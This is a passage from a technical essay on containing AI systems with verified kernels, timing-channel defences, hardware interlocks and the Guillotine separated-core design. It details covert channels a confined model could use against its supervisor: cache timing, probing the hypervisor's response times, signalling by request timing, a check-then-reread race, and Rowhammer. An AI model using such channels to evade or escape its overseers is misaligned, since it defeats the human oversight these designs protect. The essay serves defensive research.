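Permitted communication complicates the proof. In the encryption device, red's data should reach black only after encryption. A rule that forbids red to influence black would make the equation fail whenever an encrypted message arrived, but a rule that allows it would also let red send the data directly. Rushby's solution was to cut the permitted channels on paper. If red writes to a shared buffer X that the encryption unit reads, the prover replaces X with X₁ in red's code and X₂ in the encryption unit's. If the components of the altered system are completely isolated, the shared buffers were the only channels in the original. Later definitions of noninterference handle the problem by deleting a program's actions except those whose effects are passed on by a permitted chain of actions.

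### A shared counter

A hypothetical kernel gives out numbers to two programs, Red and Black, which must not influence each other. A program might use such a number to label a new file. The kernel keeps one counter, which starts at 0. On each request it adds 1 and returns the result, and each program can see only the last number it received.

| Sequence of requests | Black's number, one shared counter | Black's number, separate counters |
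|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 |
| Red, Black | 2 | 1 |
| Red, Red, Black | 3 | 1 |

Noninterference fails with the shared counter. Purging Red's requests from any row leaves only the single request in the top row, but Black's number differs from row to row. Red can use this difference to send messages to Black. If Red can make up to 255 requests between two of Black's, the gap between Black's numbers can take 256 values, so Red can send one byte per turn.

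An attempt to prove that Red cannot affect Black fails. Suppose we say that two states look alike to Black if Black's last number is the same in both. Red's requests then leave Black's view unchanged, but two such states may have different counters, so Black's next request can return different numbers, and the states stop looking alike. If we also require the counters to be the same, the states still look alike after Black's requests, but Red's request changes the counter and therefore Black's view. No other relation works, because the three conditions would imply an equation that the table has already shown to be false.

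Giving each program its own counter fixes the problem. Two states now look alike to Black if Black's counter and last number are the same in both. Black observes only its last number, so it observes the same thing in both states. If Black makes a request from two states that look alike to it, its counter goes up by 1 in both and the request returns the same number, so the resulting states also look alike. Red's request changes only Red's counter and last number, so the states before and after it look alike to Black. All three conditions hold, and the same argument works for Red.

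The drawback of this repair is that both programs can now receive the number 1. If the numbers must be unique across the machine, the kernel can give Red odd numbers and Black even ones, and the proof still holds. A real kernel contains many shared objects like this counter. One is the pool of free memory, where one program's failed request can reveal how much memory another is using. A designer has to divide each shared object between the programs or declare it a permitted channel.

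### seL4: from specification to binary

The best-known kernel with such a proof is seL4. Its proofs form a chain, and Isabelle/HOL, a computer proof assistant, checks most of it. The top level is an abstract specification, which describes mathematically what each kernel call does to the system's state. The C code is below it. The correctness proof shows that the code refines the specification, which means that the specification permits everything the code can do. As in Rushby's method, the proof relates each lower-level state to an upper-level state and shows that steps on the two levels match.

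A further proof connects the C code to the binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. This removes the need to trust the compiler, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's could not insert a back door into the kernel unnoticed. *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* (Sison, 2024) describes the proof as fully automated.

Correctness alone does not imply secrecy. Suppose a specification requires only that the kernel return a number it has not returned before. The shared counter satisfies this specification but still leaks information. seL4 therefore has separate security proofs, which refer to capabilities. These are tokens the kernel keeps for each program to record which objects it may use and how. The integrity proof shows that a program can't change anything its capabilities don't authorise it to change. The confidentiality proof establishes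 a form of noninterference, meaning that a program can't learn information without authorisation. The specification must fully determine everything a program can observe, because otherwise the C code could make a choice that depends on a secret and so reveal it.

Each proof holds only for particular processors, because the kernel's code and the model of the hardware differ from one processor to another. The table combines Sison's summary from October 2024 with later announcements by Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs. A dash means neither source reports a proof.

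| Proof | 32-bit Arm | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code refines the specification | Yes | Yes, April 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Binary matches the C code | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes, April 2025 | Yes | – |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | Yes | – |

The table lists no security proof for 64-bit x86 processors, which most laptops and servers use. In June 2026 Proofcraft also finished verifying the RISC-V version of seL4 for machines that mix critical and less critical tasks.

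*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the original correctness proof took 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code. Moving a finished proof to another processor is also slow. In the discussion under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021), the blog's author estimated that the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm still needed a few person-years of highly specialised work. The integrity proof for that processor came a year after the correctness proof, and the confidentiality proof more than two years after it.

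### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

Besides the main hardware conditions given in the background section, the seL4 proofs assume that the short pieces of assembly code that enter and leave the kernel and manage the caches work correctly. The theorems apply to a kernel that is already in memory in a correct initial state, so they do not cover the boot code that puts it there. An error in that code could leave a page table wrong.

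Devices that write directly to memory are harder to handle. The British designers of 1981 could ban direct memory access, but a ban is hardly practical for AI, because accelerators depend on direct access to move large amounts of data. The trusted computing base must then include either every driver for such a device or the separate unit that restricts devices, along with that unit's settings.

A less obvious gap is at the top of the chain, between the abstract specification and the seL4 manual. Programmers write their software according to the manual, which describes each kernel call in English, but Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved the specification does what the manual describes. The difficult cases are calls that wait for another program. A program waiting for a signal may sleep while the kernel handles any number of unrelated calls,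 until another program sends the signal. A proof has to show that none of those unrelated calls disturbs anything the sleeping program relies on. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for such a call, and reported that the first few cases for seL4 were nearly complete. Until such proofs exist, the verification of a program running on seL4 depends partly on the assumption that the kernel behaves as the manual describes.

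### How AI has changed the cost

A proof assistant rejects any invalid proof, however persuasive it looks. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because the model can simply try again after a wrong attempt. Kleppmann expected the economics of verification to change completely, and by late 2026 there was strong evidence of this. *lf-lean*, from the company Theorem, reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with verification, using about two person-days of human effort. By the company's own estimate, the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. However, textbook material is tidier than working software.

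Theorem then worked with Anthropic on real code. In October, they announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that all of the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. For each library, programmers had written small test programs that pass an input to one of its functions. Claude turned these tests into theorems, each stating that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ of just one kilobyte.

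RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the functions through which the tests call the libraries, and total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has 600,000 lines, three times the length of the original seL4 proof. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them. Where a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude corrected the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing missed it.

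These results are narrower than seL4's. They cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs in a modelled Linux environment, with inputs within the stated bounds. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, whereas seL4's correctness proof covers everything the C code does. The theorems also don't establish whether one program can learn another's secrets. Dividing 20 person-years by 123 is therefore not a valid measure of progress. Still, ruling out memory errors removes a very common way of breaking into software, and hardly any of these libraries would have justified years of specialist work.

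Other groups have proved more than the absence of crashes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. Tegmark's group had also set out to verify this library. Linking the binary to the specification took 5.3 million lines of proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 processor, including the standard C library. Both projects, like Anthropic's, verify the binary instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as Leip notes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, shows what can happen when a proof doesn't cover everything in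 the binary. A compression program had a correctness proof in the language Lean, but fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which had no such proof.

### Kernels and processors

Proofs about a single Linux program assume that Linux itself behaves as expected, but no one has verified Linux because it is far too large. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports initial theorems about one driver, such as that certain checks never halt the kernel. The company also ran all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust code through the first stage of its method, which translates code into a form suitable for proofs. Most of Linux is written in another language, C, and amounts to tens of millions of lines.

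For a small kernel, however, there is now a result comparable to seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, the teaching system that the background section used to follow a file request. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The work, including the development of a new proof framework, took two researchers 102 days, or roughly half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for each line of code. The researchers laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Both are specialists who could draw on decades of earlier research, including seL4, so a less experienced team might not match their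 speed.

The theorem guarantees that if a user types a command that should print "hello world", the system can print only that, apart from a defined set of error messages. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to cover much that seL4's proofs assume. Their model starts when the power comes on and includes the boot code, eight cores running at the same time, a disk controller that writes directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. They found 11 bugs in xv6, which universities have used for years, and some of the bugs would crash the kernel.

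The theorem also covers untrusted programs. A user can run any unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted environment provided by the kernel. Until the next restart, the theorem puts no limit on what such a program prints. But the program can't corrupt the kernel, and it can't change any files except those already open to it when it starts. After a restart, the system again behaves as specified. These limits on damage are close to what one would want for an AI program that nobody can verify.

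Kaashoek and Zeldovich state that their xv6 proof does not cover noninterference, so it does not rule out one program leaking data to another. No prover could prove noninterference for xv6 in its present form, because the property is false. The kernel numbers new programs from one shared counter and tells a program the number of each new program it starts, so a program can detect that others have been starting programs too. This is the failing example from above, inside a verified kernel. Making noninterference true would mean redesigning xv6 so that programs share much less. seL4's designers accepted restrictions of that kind from early on, which is a large part of why a confidentiality proof was possible. The xv6 result makes it plausible that AI could now produce a proof like seL4's in months, but this is still an open question.

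The xv6 proof also depends on a description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal model of the RISC-V instruction set and found a bug in that model. Their model of memory assumes that one core's writes become visible to other cores in the order they were made. The RISC-V standard also permits chips that do not guarantee this, and the theorem might not hold on those chips.

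No AI-written proof of comparable scope seems to exist for a processor design. Chipmakers have long used formal methods on parts of their processors, such as arithmetic units. A proof that a whole design follows its instruction set would remove one large assumption from all the results above. But it would not extend noninterference to everything programs share on the chip, because the instruction set does not describe the caches and predictors through which one program can slow another down.

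## Leaks through timing

Two programs that share no memory can still signal to each other through a shared processor's caches and predictors. The traces one program leaves there remain when the processor switches to the other, and they affect how fast the second program runs. The seL4 and xv6 proofs do not cover timing, so they do not rule out such signals.

### How a cache carries a message

Suppose that a sender and a receiver take turns on one processor core. The receiver reads a large block of its own memory, which fills the cache with its data. The sender then runs and reads some of its own memory, which pushes part of the receiver's data out. When the receiver runs again, it reads its block a second time and measures how long this takes. If the sender displaced *s* lines (the small blocks in which a cache stores data), the second reading takes longer by

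*s* × (t_miss − t_hit),

where t_hit is the time to read a line that is still in the cache and t_miss is the longer time to fetch one from memory. The receiver can work out *s* from the delay, although neither program has touched the other's memory. The same method works on the instruction cache, the store of recent address translations and the branch predictor.

The sender may also leak information unintentionally. The instruction cache holds recently executed code, so probing it shows which routines another program has been running. If a decryption program runs a certain routine only when a bit of the key is 1, the sequence of routines reveals the key. In Omohundro's example, one virtual machine recovered another's decryption key through this kind of leak.

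In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that also works on programs without such a flaw. A processor waiting for data guesses which way a branch will go and starts executing that path. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the lines it fetched stay in the cache. An attacker who can influence the guess can make a victim program fetch a line whose address depends on a secret, and can then identify that line by timing. Nearly every high-performance processor since the mid-1990s was vulnerable to attacks of this class, according to Lau's MIT doctoral thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026).

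Simple arithmetic gives an upper bound on how much a cache can carry. A cache consists of sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them. Suppose that the cache has 64 sets, that each set carries one bit per switch (displaced or not), and that the processor switches programs 100 times a second. The channel then carries at most

64 × 100 = 6,400 bits per second.

If only these two programs are running, half of the switches go from the receiver to the sender, and the limit falls to 3,200 bits per second. The limit would be higher if the receiver could count which of a set's eight lines had gone, since each set would then carry up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. At 6,400 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 0.04 seconds, and 100 gigabytes of model weights leak in about four years. A channel of this size is therefore a serious threat to keys and short messages, but a much smaller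 threat to very large files.

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) measured such a channel on CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor. The sender encoded a number in the amount of data cache it displaced, and the receiver learned 1.6 bits per round on average. If the two programs took turns of one millisecond each, a 256-bit key would leak in less than 320 milliseconds, a rate of about 800 bits per second. The encoding was deliberately simple, and a better one would leak the key faster.

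### Divide, erase and wait

Computer designers have mostly responded to timing attacks one at a time. Lau describes how each defence failed once someone exploited a part of the chip it did not cover. Another approach is to randomise where a cache places its data, but Wistoff and colleagues consider this insufficient because the added noise slows the leak without stopping it. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues proposed and built into an experimental version of seL4, is meant to cover every part of the processor that programs share.

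The operating system can divide the large caches outside the cores between programs. The physical address of a piece of memory determines which cache sets can hold it, so the operating system can give each program only memory that maps to that program's own sets. This technique is called cache colouring. The number of "colours" is fixed, and they are all the same size. Sison notes that this makes poor use of memory.

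Colouring does not work for the small caches and predictors inside a core. They are too small to divide, and programs access them through virtual addresses, which the operating system does not control. The operating system therefore has to erase them whenever it switches programs.

Erasing a cache can itself leak information, because the processor must first write any unsaved changes to main memory, which takes time. On CVA6, writing back a data cache full of changes takes about 18,600 cycles, or roughly nine for each of its 2,048 lines. A sender can therefore control how long the switch takes by changing more or fewer lines. Wistoff and colleagues measured how much information a receiver could get from the length of the gap between its turns. Without any defence, it got 1.3 bits per round. Erasing the caches at every switch raised this to 7.3 bits, out of a possible 8. They then made every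 switch last as long as the slowest possible one, and could no longer distinguish the leak from noise.

The kernel also leaves traces in the caches when it works for a program, so Ge and colleagues gave each security domain (a group of programs that may share information) its own copy of the kernel. A program can also leak information through interrupts. It can start a disk operation timed to finish during another program's turn, and the other program can notice the pause while the kernel handles the interrupt. Time protection therefore holds back each domain's interrupts until that domain runs again.

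In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues model a switch between domains as four steps.

1. Erase the traces in the large caches of the few pieces of kernel data that all domains share.
2. Erase everything inside the core that depends on past activity.
3. Move to the next domain in a fixed schedule.
4. Wait until a predetermined time.

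The schedule has to be fixed because a domain that could end its turn early could send a message to the next domain by changing when that domain starts. These steps also assume that only one domain uses a core at a time. Many processors can run two programs on one core at once, so the operating system has to turn this feature off or reserve it for programs in the same domain.

### The fence.t instruction

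Step 2 requires hardware support, so Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6. It erases the traces inside the core and then waits until a set time. They built and compared three versions.

- The **basic flush** erases the parts that attacks usually exploit, which are the caches, the stored address translations and the branch predictors.
- The **full flush** also resets smaller parts that a close study of the design had turned up, such as the generator of pseudo-random numbers that decides which cache line to replace.
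- **Microreset** clears everything in the core except what the instruction set requires it to keep, such as the contents of the registers.

The researchers tested them by running a sender and a receiver on seL4 and repeating each attack a million times. They measured the leak as mutual information, the average amount that the receiver's timings reveal about the sender's secret. Noise alone produces a small positive value, so they paired secrets and timings at random to find the highest value that noise would plausibly cause. The table gives the results for one of two cache designs, in thousandths of a bit per round, with the noise limit in brackets. A value above the limit indicates a leak.

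| Part of the core | No defence | Basic flush | Full flush | Microreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache | 1,629 (0.5) | 10.7 (1.6) | 248.4 (10.0) | 21.9 (27.8) |
| Instruction cache | 1,891 (0.5) | 9.5 (1.4) | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
| Address translations | 378 (0.1) | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch targets | 3,611 (0.1) | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
| Branch history | 3,933 (0.4) | 137.4 (160.5) | 161.0 (160.0) | 0 (0) |

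The full flush erased more than the basic flush but leaked more through the data cache. Whether this leak appeared depended on the hardware's starting state. A simulation showed that the erase signal reached different parts of the core in different clock cycles, so information could pass from a part that had not yet been reset to one that had. Microreset holds the signal for 16 cycles to prevent this. It also clears everything by default, so designers do not need to find every part that might leak.

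With the other cache design, the instruction cache reading under Microreset was 13.5, slightly above the limit of 13.4. The limit is a 95 percent threshold, so occasional readings above it are expected even without a leak. More importantly, the tests used only one method of attack on five parts of one processor, so they can't rule out other leaks.

The overhead is low. With a cache that holds unwritten changes, fence.t adds about 21,000 cycles to each switch, or 2.1 percent of the processor's time at 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second. The processor spends nearly all of those cycles writing the data cache back to memory. With the cache design in the table, which writes every change to memory immediately, the overhead is about 0.3 percent. The additions increase the core's area by 0.4 percent.

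CVA6 is a simple processor that executes instructions in order. Faster processors execute them out of order, which makes their internal state harder to erase. They have more physical registers than the instruction set defines, and a table records which physical register currently holds the value of each defined register. The table affects timing, so it has to be cleared, but the processor would then lose track of the program's data. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) solves this with software. The operating system copies the registers to memory, clears the core and loads them back.

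The researchers also tested the method on OpenC910, a commercial out-of-order processor design published by T-Head. The processor already had instructions for erasing its caches and predictors, so they needed to add only one, to clear the core's remaining storage elements. Leaks through the data cache, the instruction cache and the branch history all fell below the noise limit. Benchmark programs ran 1.0 percent slower on average, and the chip's area did not noticeably change. However, this test switched programs only 100 times a second at an assumed 1 GHz, a tenth of the rate used for the 2.1 percent figure for CVA6.

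### What the hardware has to promise

Instruction sets don't specify timing, so chipmakers can add any cache or predictor they like. Time protection needs a stronger hardware-software contract. Every part of the chip that keeps traces of past activity and can affect later timing must be either divisible between domains or erasable on command. Erasing must also have a known maximum time, which is needed to set the wait in step 4. Chipmakers would not have to disclose how their caches work or fix the duration of any instruction.

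Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested did not meet this standard. They had no instruction for erasing many parts of the core, some of which could not be switched off either. The x86 processors could erase the small data cache only by erasing every larger cache too, which takes far too long. Software can try to displace old data by reading a lot of new data, but whether this works depends on how the cache chooses which lines to replace. On CVA6, this method took about ten times as long as fence.t and still leaked 1.2 bits per round through the data cache. According to the Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW Sydney, where Sison works, a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add fence.t to the instruction set.

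Time protection does not stop a program from leaking its own secrets through how long it takes to answer a request. Programmers of cryptographic software avoid this by writing code in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret. This works only with a guarantee that nothing else affects the processor's timing, which Lau calls a leakage contract. A multiplier that finishes early when one of its inputs is zero would violate a contract that specifies constant-time multiplication. HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes such a guarantee, but Lau notes that some Arm and older x86 processors do not meet it. A hostile program would not follow these programming rules. If a confined AI may send answers to the outside world, it can encode a message in when it sends them, whatever contract the processor meets.

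### Proofs about operating systems

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposed a way to prove that a system has no timing leaks without reasoning about time. If two domains share no state that can affect timing, neither can influence the other's speed. The problem then resembles the one that seL4's proofs had already solved for memory.

Sison and colleagues gave the first formal definition of time protection in 2023 and used a proof assistant to prove that a general model of an operating system satisfies it. The definition extends what a program observes in the noninterference formula to include the clock and the state of the caches. It also covers systems where some communication is permitted. For example, a web browser that holds passwords might be allowed to reach the network only through a trusted encryption program. Under the definition, the browser can pass messages to the encryption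 program but must not pass anything more through the caches.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, began to connect this definition to seL4. They could not use the exact sequence of memory accesses, because processors reorder accesses in undocumented ways. Instead they consider the set A of all addresses that the kernel might touch while serving a domain, and the set P of addresses that belong to that domain. If

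A ⊆ P

for every domain, then no order of accesses within A can affect another domain's timing, provided the hardware keeps its side of the contract. The set A may be larger than necessary without harming the proof, as long as it stays inside P. The result covers a single core and complete isolation between domains. It leaves out the connections between cores and the memory controllers, through which programs running at the same time can slow each other down.

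The proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. In September, Sison (*Where are we with Time Protection?*, 2026) reported that the first plan, which recorded the touched addresses as the kernel ran, had broken hundreds of steps in the existing proofs. Many of those steps relied on the kernel's state staying the same, but recording the addresses changed it. The new plan fixes the set of addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never holds a reference to an object outside it. That proof was still in progress for the abstract specification, and the proof for the C code has to follow. The wait in step 4 also requires an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026) are redoing the analysis that provides this limit.

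It is still hard for an operator to give a confined program data without letting it send anything back. If the program shares a page of memory with the sender, it can signal by reading the page, because reading changes what is in the cache and the sender can time the effect. Copying the data to separate memory closes this channel but adds 19 to 34 percent overhead per page, according to Sison. The group is now working with Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on CVA6. Cheshire's large cache has divisions that software can resize and erase one at a time.

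### Lau's proofs about processor designs

All these results assume that the hardware does what the contract requires. Lau proves such properties for the hardware itself, down to the circuit level. The thesis describes two methods, each with a processor built to demonstrate it.

The first method, MTIsolation, revives Rushby's idea of separate machines and applies it to every clock cycle. The theorem is that two domains sharing a chip behave, including in their timing, as if each ran on its own machine with only the permitted connections. Switching to a new domain counts as discarding the old machine and starting a fresh one, so nothing may carry over in a cache or predictor. Because the specification does not describe the machines' internal workings, Lau could add a better branch predictor in about a day without changing the proof, though adding caches took three to four weeks.

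The demonstration is a two-core RISC-V processor with shared memory, whereas the seL4 work covered a single core. The cores access memory in fixed turns, so heavy use by one can't slow the other. Lau also gives an example of a flaw that tests might miss. A design could "erase" a cache instantly by numbering the turns and ignoring lines with old numbers. But the counter has a limited number of digits, and when it restarts from zero, some old lines become valid again. This flaw would make the proof fail, even if tests never ran long enough to reach it.

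MTIsolation does not require erasing to take constant time. Lau says such a requirement would be easy to specify but might reduce speed too much. The measurements on CVA6 suggest that omitting the requirement could reopen a large timing channel on some designs.

The second method, Granite, proves that a processor computes correctly and that its timing depends only on what its leakage contract allows. Lau applied it to a processor with branch prediction and interrupts, then combined the result with an analysis of a small encryption program. Together, the two prove that the program, running on that processor, does not reveal its secrets through timing in any clock cycle. This proof does not rely on the contract being right, because the contract is only an intermediate step. Contracts can contain errors, and Lau found one while writing the proof.

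Both processors are small designs that execute instructions in order and support only part of their instruction set. Neither method shows that a processor ever finishes its work, and Lau points out that a device that does nothing leaks no secrets.

### Commercial processors and accelerators

None of these proofs covers a processor used in ordinary laptops or data centres. The closest result is the test on OpenC910, a commercial design, but it consists of measurements, not proofs. Commercial processors are much more complex than Lau's, and most of their designs are secret. A manufacturer could in principle prove a contract in private, but outsiders would need the design to check the proof. AI that writes proofs may shorten the work on seL4, but it can't supply a missing description of a chip.

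Commercial security features do not fill this gap. Intel's SGX protects a program's memory even from the operating system, but its threat model excluded timing and similar leaks, which attackers used to extract SGX's central keys. Lau writes that SGX's successors from Intel, AMD and Arm make some attacks harder but leave timing channels open.

The existing proofs apply even less to AI accelerators, and none of the work above tests one. A graphics processor runs thousands of threads at once, and they share a large cache and the connections to memory. Erasing at each switch does not help when two programs run at the same time, and the seL4 work excludes shared connections and memory controllers altogether. Lau's fixed turns would address this, but each of two domains would then get at most half of the memory bandwidth, even while the other was idle. This is a serious drawback for large AI models,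 whose speed often depends on how fast the chip can read their weights. A simpler option is to give one domain the whole accelerator and erase the chip's state before the next domain starts. The manufacturer would still have to guarantee that the erase operation covers every cache and buffer on the chip.

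## Separate processors and interlocks that the AI's software cannot reach

An interlock is a physical mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. In the hypothetical X-ray cabinet described earlier, the beam's power could run through a switch in the door frame that closes only while the door is shut. Opening the door would then cut the power even if the program were faulty or hostile, and a proof of this would need to cover only the switch and the wiring. Similarly, a computer can run the AI's program and the program that supervises it on separate processors. This also removes many of the shared caches and predictors that time protection has to divide or erase.

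### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened when Atomic Energy of Canada Limited replaced interlocks with software in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, and this took about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. X-ray treatment needed the target and a filter that absorbs much of the radiation, while electron treatment needed magnets that spread the beam. An X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the electron position was therefore extremely dangerous. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits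 that monitored the beam. AECL did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The program was already setting the machine's magnets for the first entry, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. One routine had taken the beam settings from the X-ray entry, while another moved the turntable to match the corrected one. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The radiation overloaded the dose sensors, so the console showed far too low a dose, and the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. The same fault occurred at the clinic again in April, and that patient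 also died.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the university's machine, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the two machines shared the faulty code but had different interlocks. A drawback of the interlocks is that they hid the bug from the people who reused the software.

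AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. In September 1985, six months before the first Tyler accident, a consultant hired after an accident in Ontario recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner argue that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than software, which makes hardware failures easier to protect against. Leveson (2017) reported in *The Therac-25* that manufacturers in many industries were still replacing interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

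The Therac-25's software was faulty but not hostile. An interlock that blocks a strong beam when the turntable is in the wrong position would work equally well against a hostile program, because it blocks the command regardless of why the program gave it. But designers must know in advance which combinations are dangerous, and a hostile program could search for a harmful action that no interlock covers.

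### Guillotine's two sets of cores

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer built around this kind of separation. The assumed attacker is a trained AI model that tries to escape while people are using it. The paper describes a design, and no prototype seems to have followed.

An ordinary server runs the hypervisor and the programs it supervises on the same cores. Guillotine has hypervisor cores for the supervising software and model cores for the model's code. Each set has its own caches and main memory, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A wrong page-table entry therefore could not expose the hypervisor's data to the model.

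Control buses from the hypervisor cores to the model cores let a hypervisor core pause a model core, read or change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, erase its caches and predictors, or switch off its power. Another private bus lets the hypervisor core read and write the model's memory while the model cores are halted. The model cores can send interrupts to the hypervisor cores but have no instructions for controlling them. The model cores also need less circuitry than ordinary server cores, which have a special mode for hypervisors and an extra layer of page tables to keep guests apart. This should make the model cores easier to model and verify.

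After loading the model's code, the hypervisor core locks the circuit that applies the model core's page tables. The model can then neither change its code nor mark new memory as executable, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself. But if the approved code includes an interpreter (a program that carries out instructions stored as data), the model can still write new programs for the interpreter to run. A neural network's behaviour also depends mainly on its weights, which are data. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the memory that holds the weights too, but a model still needs some writable memory for its working notes.

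The design is least clear about accelerators. Model cores can reach a graphics processor only by sending a request to the hypervisor, as they would for a disk. But graphics processors do most of the computation in running a model, and they run their own programs from their own memory. The lock on executable memory applies to model cores, so accelerators would need a similar lock.

### One request from start to finish

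Suppose that a model needs a document from a database on another computer.

1. The model's code writes its request into a region of memory that both sets of cores can reach. It then writes to the address of its network port, which represents its permission to use one particular device.
2. This write interrupts a hypervisor core. A circuit limits the rate of interrupts so that the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor.
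3. The hypervisor core reads and records the request, then decides whether to allow it.
4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core opens an encrypted connection, which identifies the sender as a Guillotine system, and fetches the document.
5. The hypervisor core puts the document into the shared region and interrupts the model core.
6. The model core reads the document.

The third step has a well-known pitfall, because the model can write to the shared region at any time. If the hypervisor core checked the request there and then read it again to carry it out, the model could substitute a different request between the two readings. The hypervisor core should therefore copy the request into its own memory first, then check and carry out only the copy. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor formally verified, as seL4 is, and the proof would have to cover changes the model makes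 to shared memory while a request is being handled.

The hypervisor's job resembles that of the censor in Rushby's encryption device but is harder, because a model's requests may contain anything from a search query to a program.

### Leaks that disappear and leaks that remain

The model and the hypervisor in Guillotine never use the same cache, so the cache attacks described earlier would not work between them. Attacks through shared branch predictors or stored address translations would fail for the same reason. The two never take turns on a core, so nothing has to be erased when one stops running and the other starts. Separate memory chips would also prevent the model from using Rowhammer to flip bits in the hypervisor's memory.

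The shared region is the exception. If the hypervisor's own data were in neighbouring rows of the same chip, a model might be able to flip bits in that data by reading the shared region very rapidly. A careful designer would therefore put the region on its own chip. The two sets of cores can also slow each other down when they use the region at the same time, which gives the model some information about when the hypervisor is active.

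Response times reveal more. Suppose that the hypervisor compares each requested address with a list and stops at the first match. A model with a clock could then estimate how far down the list the address is. If it can distinguish four response times, each reply carries up to two bits about the hypervisor's internal state, so 1,000 requests a second could reveal up to

2 × 1,000 = 2,000 bits per second.

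The hypervisor could prevent this by releasing every answer after a fixed delay, like the wait at the end of a time-protected switch.

A model can also signal to the outside world by choosing when to make permitted requests. If the hypervisor releases at most one message every 10 milliseconds, the model can send one bit per slot by either sending a message or staying silent, which gives 100 bits per second. At that rate, it could leak a 256-bit key in about 2.6 seconds. The hypervisor could close this channel by filling empty slots with dummy messages, but the contents of the permitted messages could still carry much more information.

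Mickens and colleagues want to eliminate timing leaks largely to stop the model from learning how the hypervisor works. This is a worthwhile extra defence, but the system's safety should not depend on it, because the design is public and a future model's training data may well include it.

### Disconnection and voting

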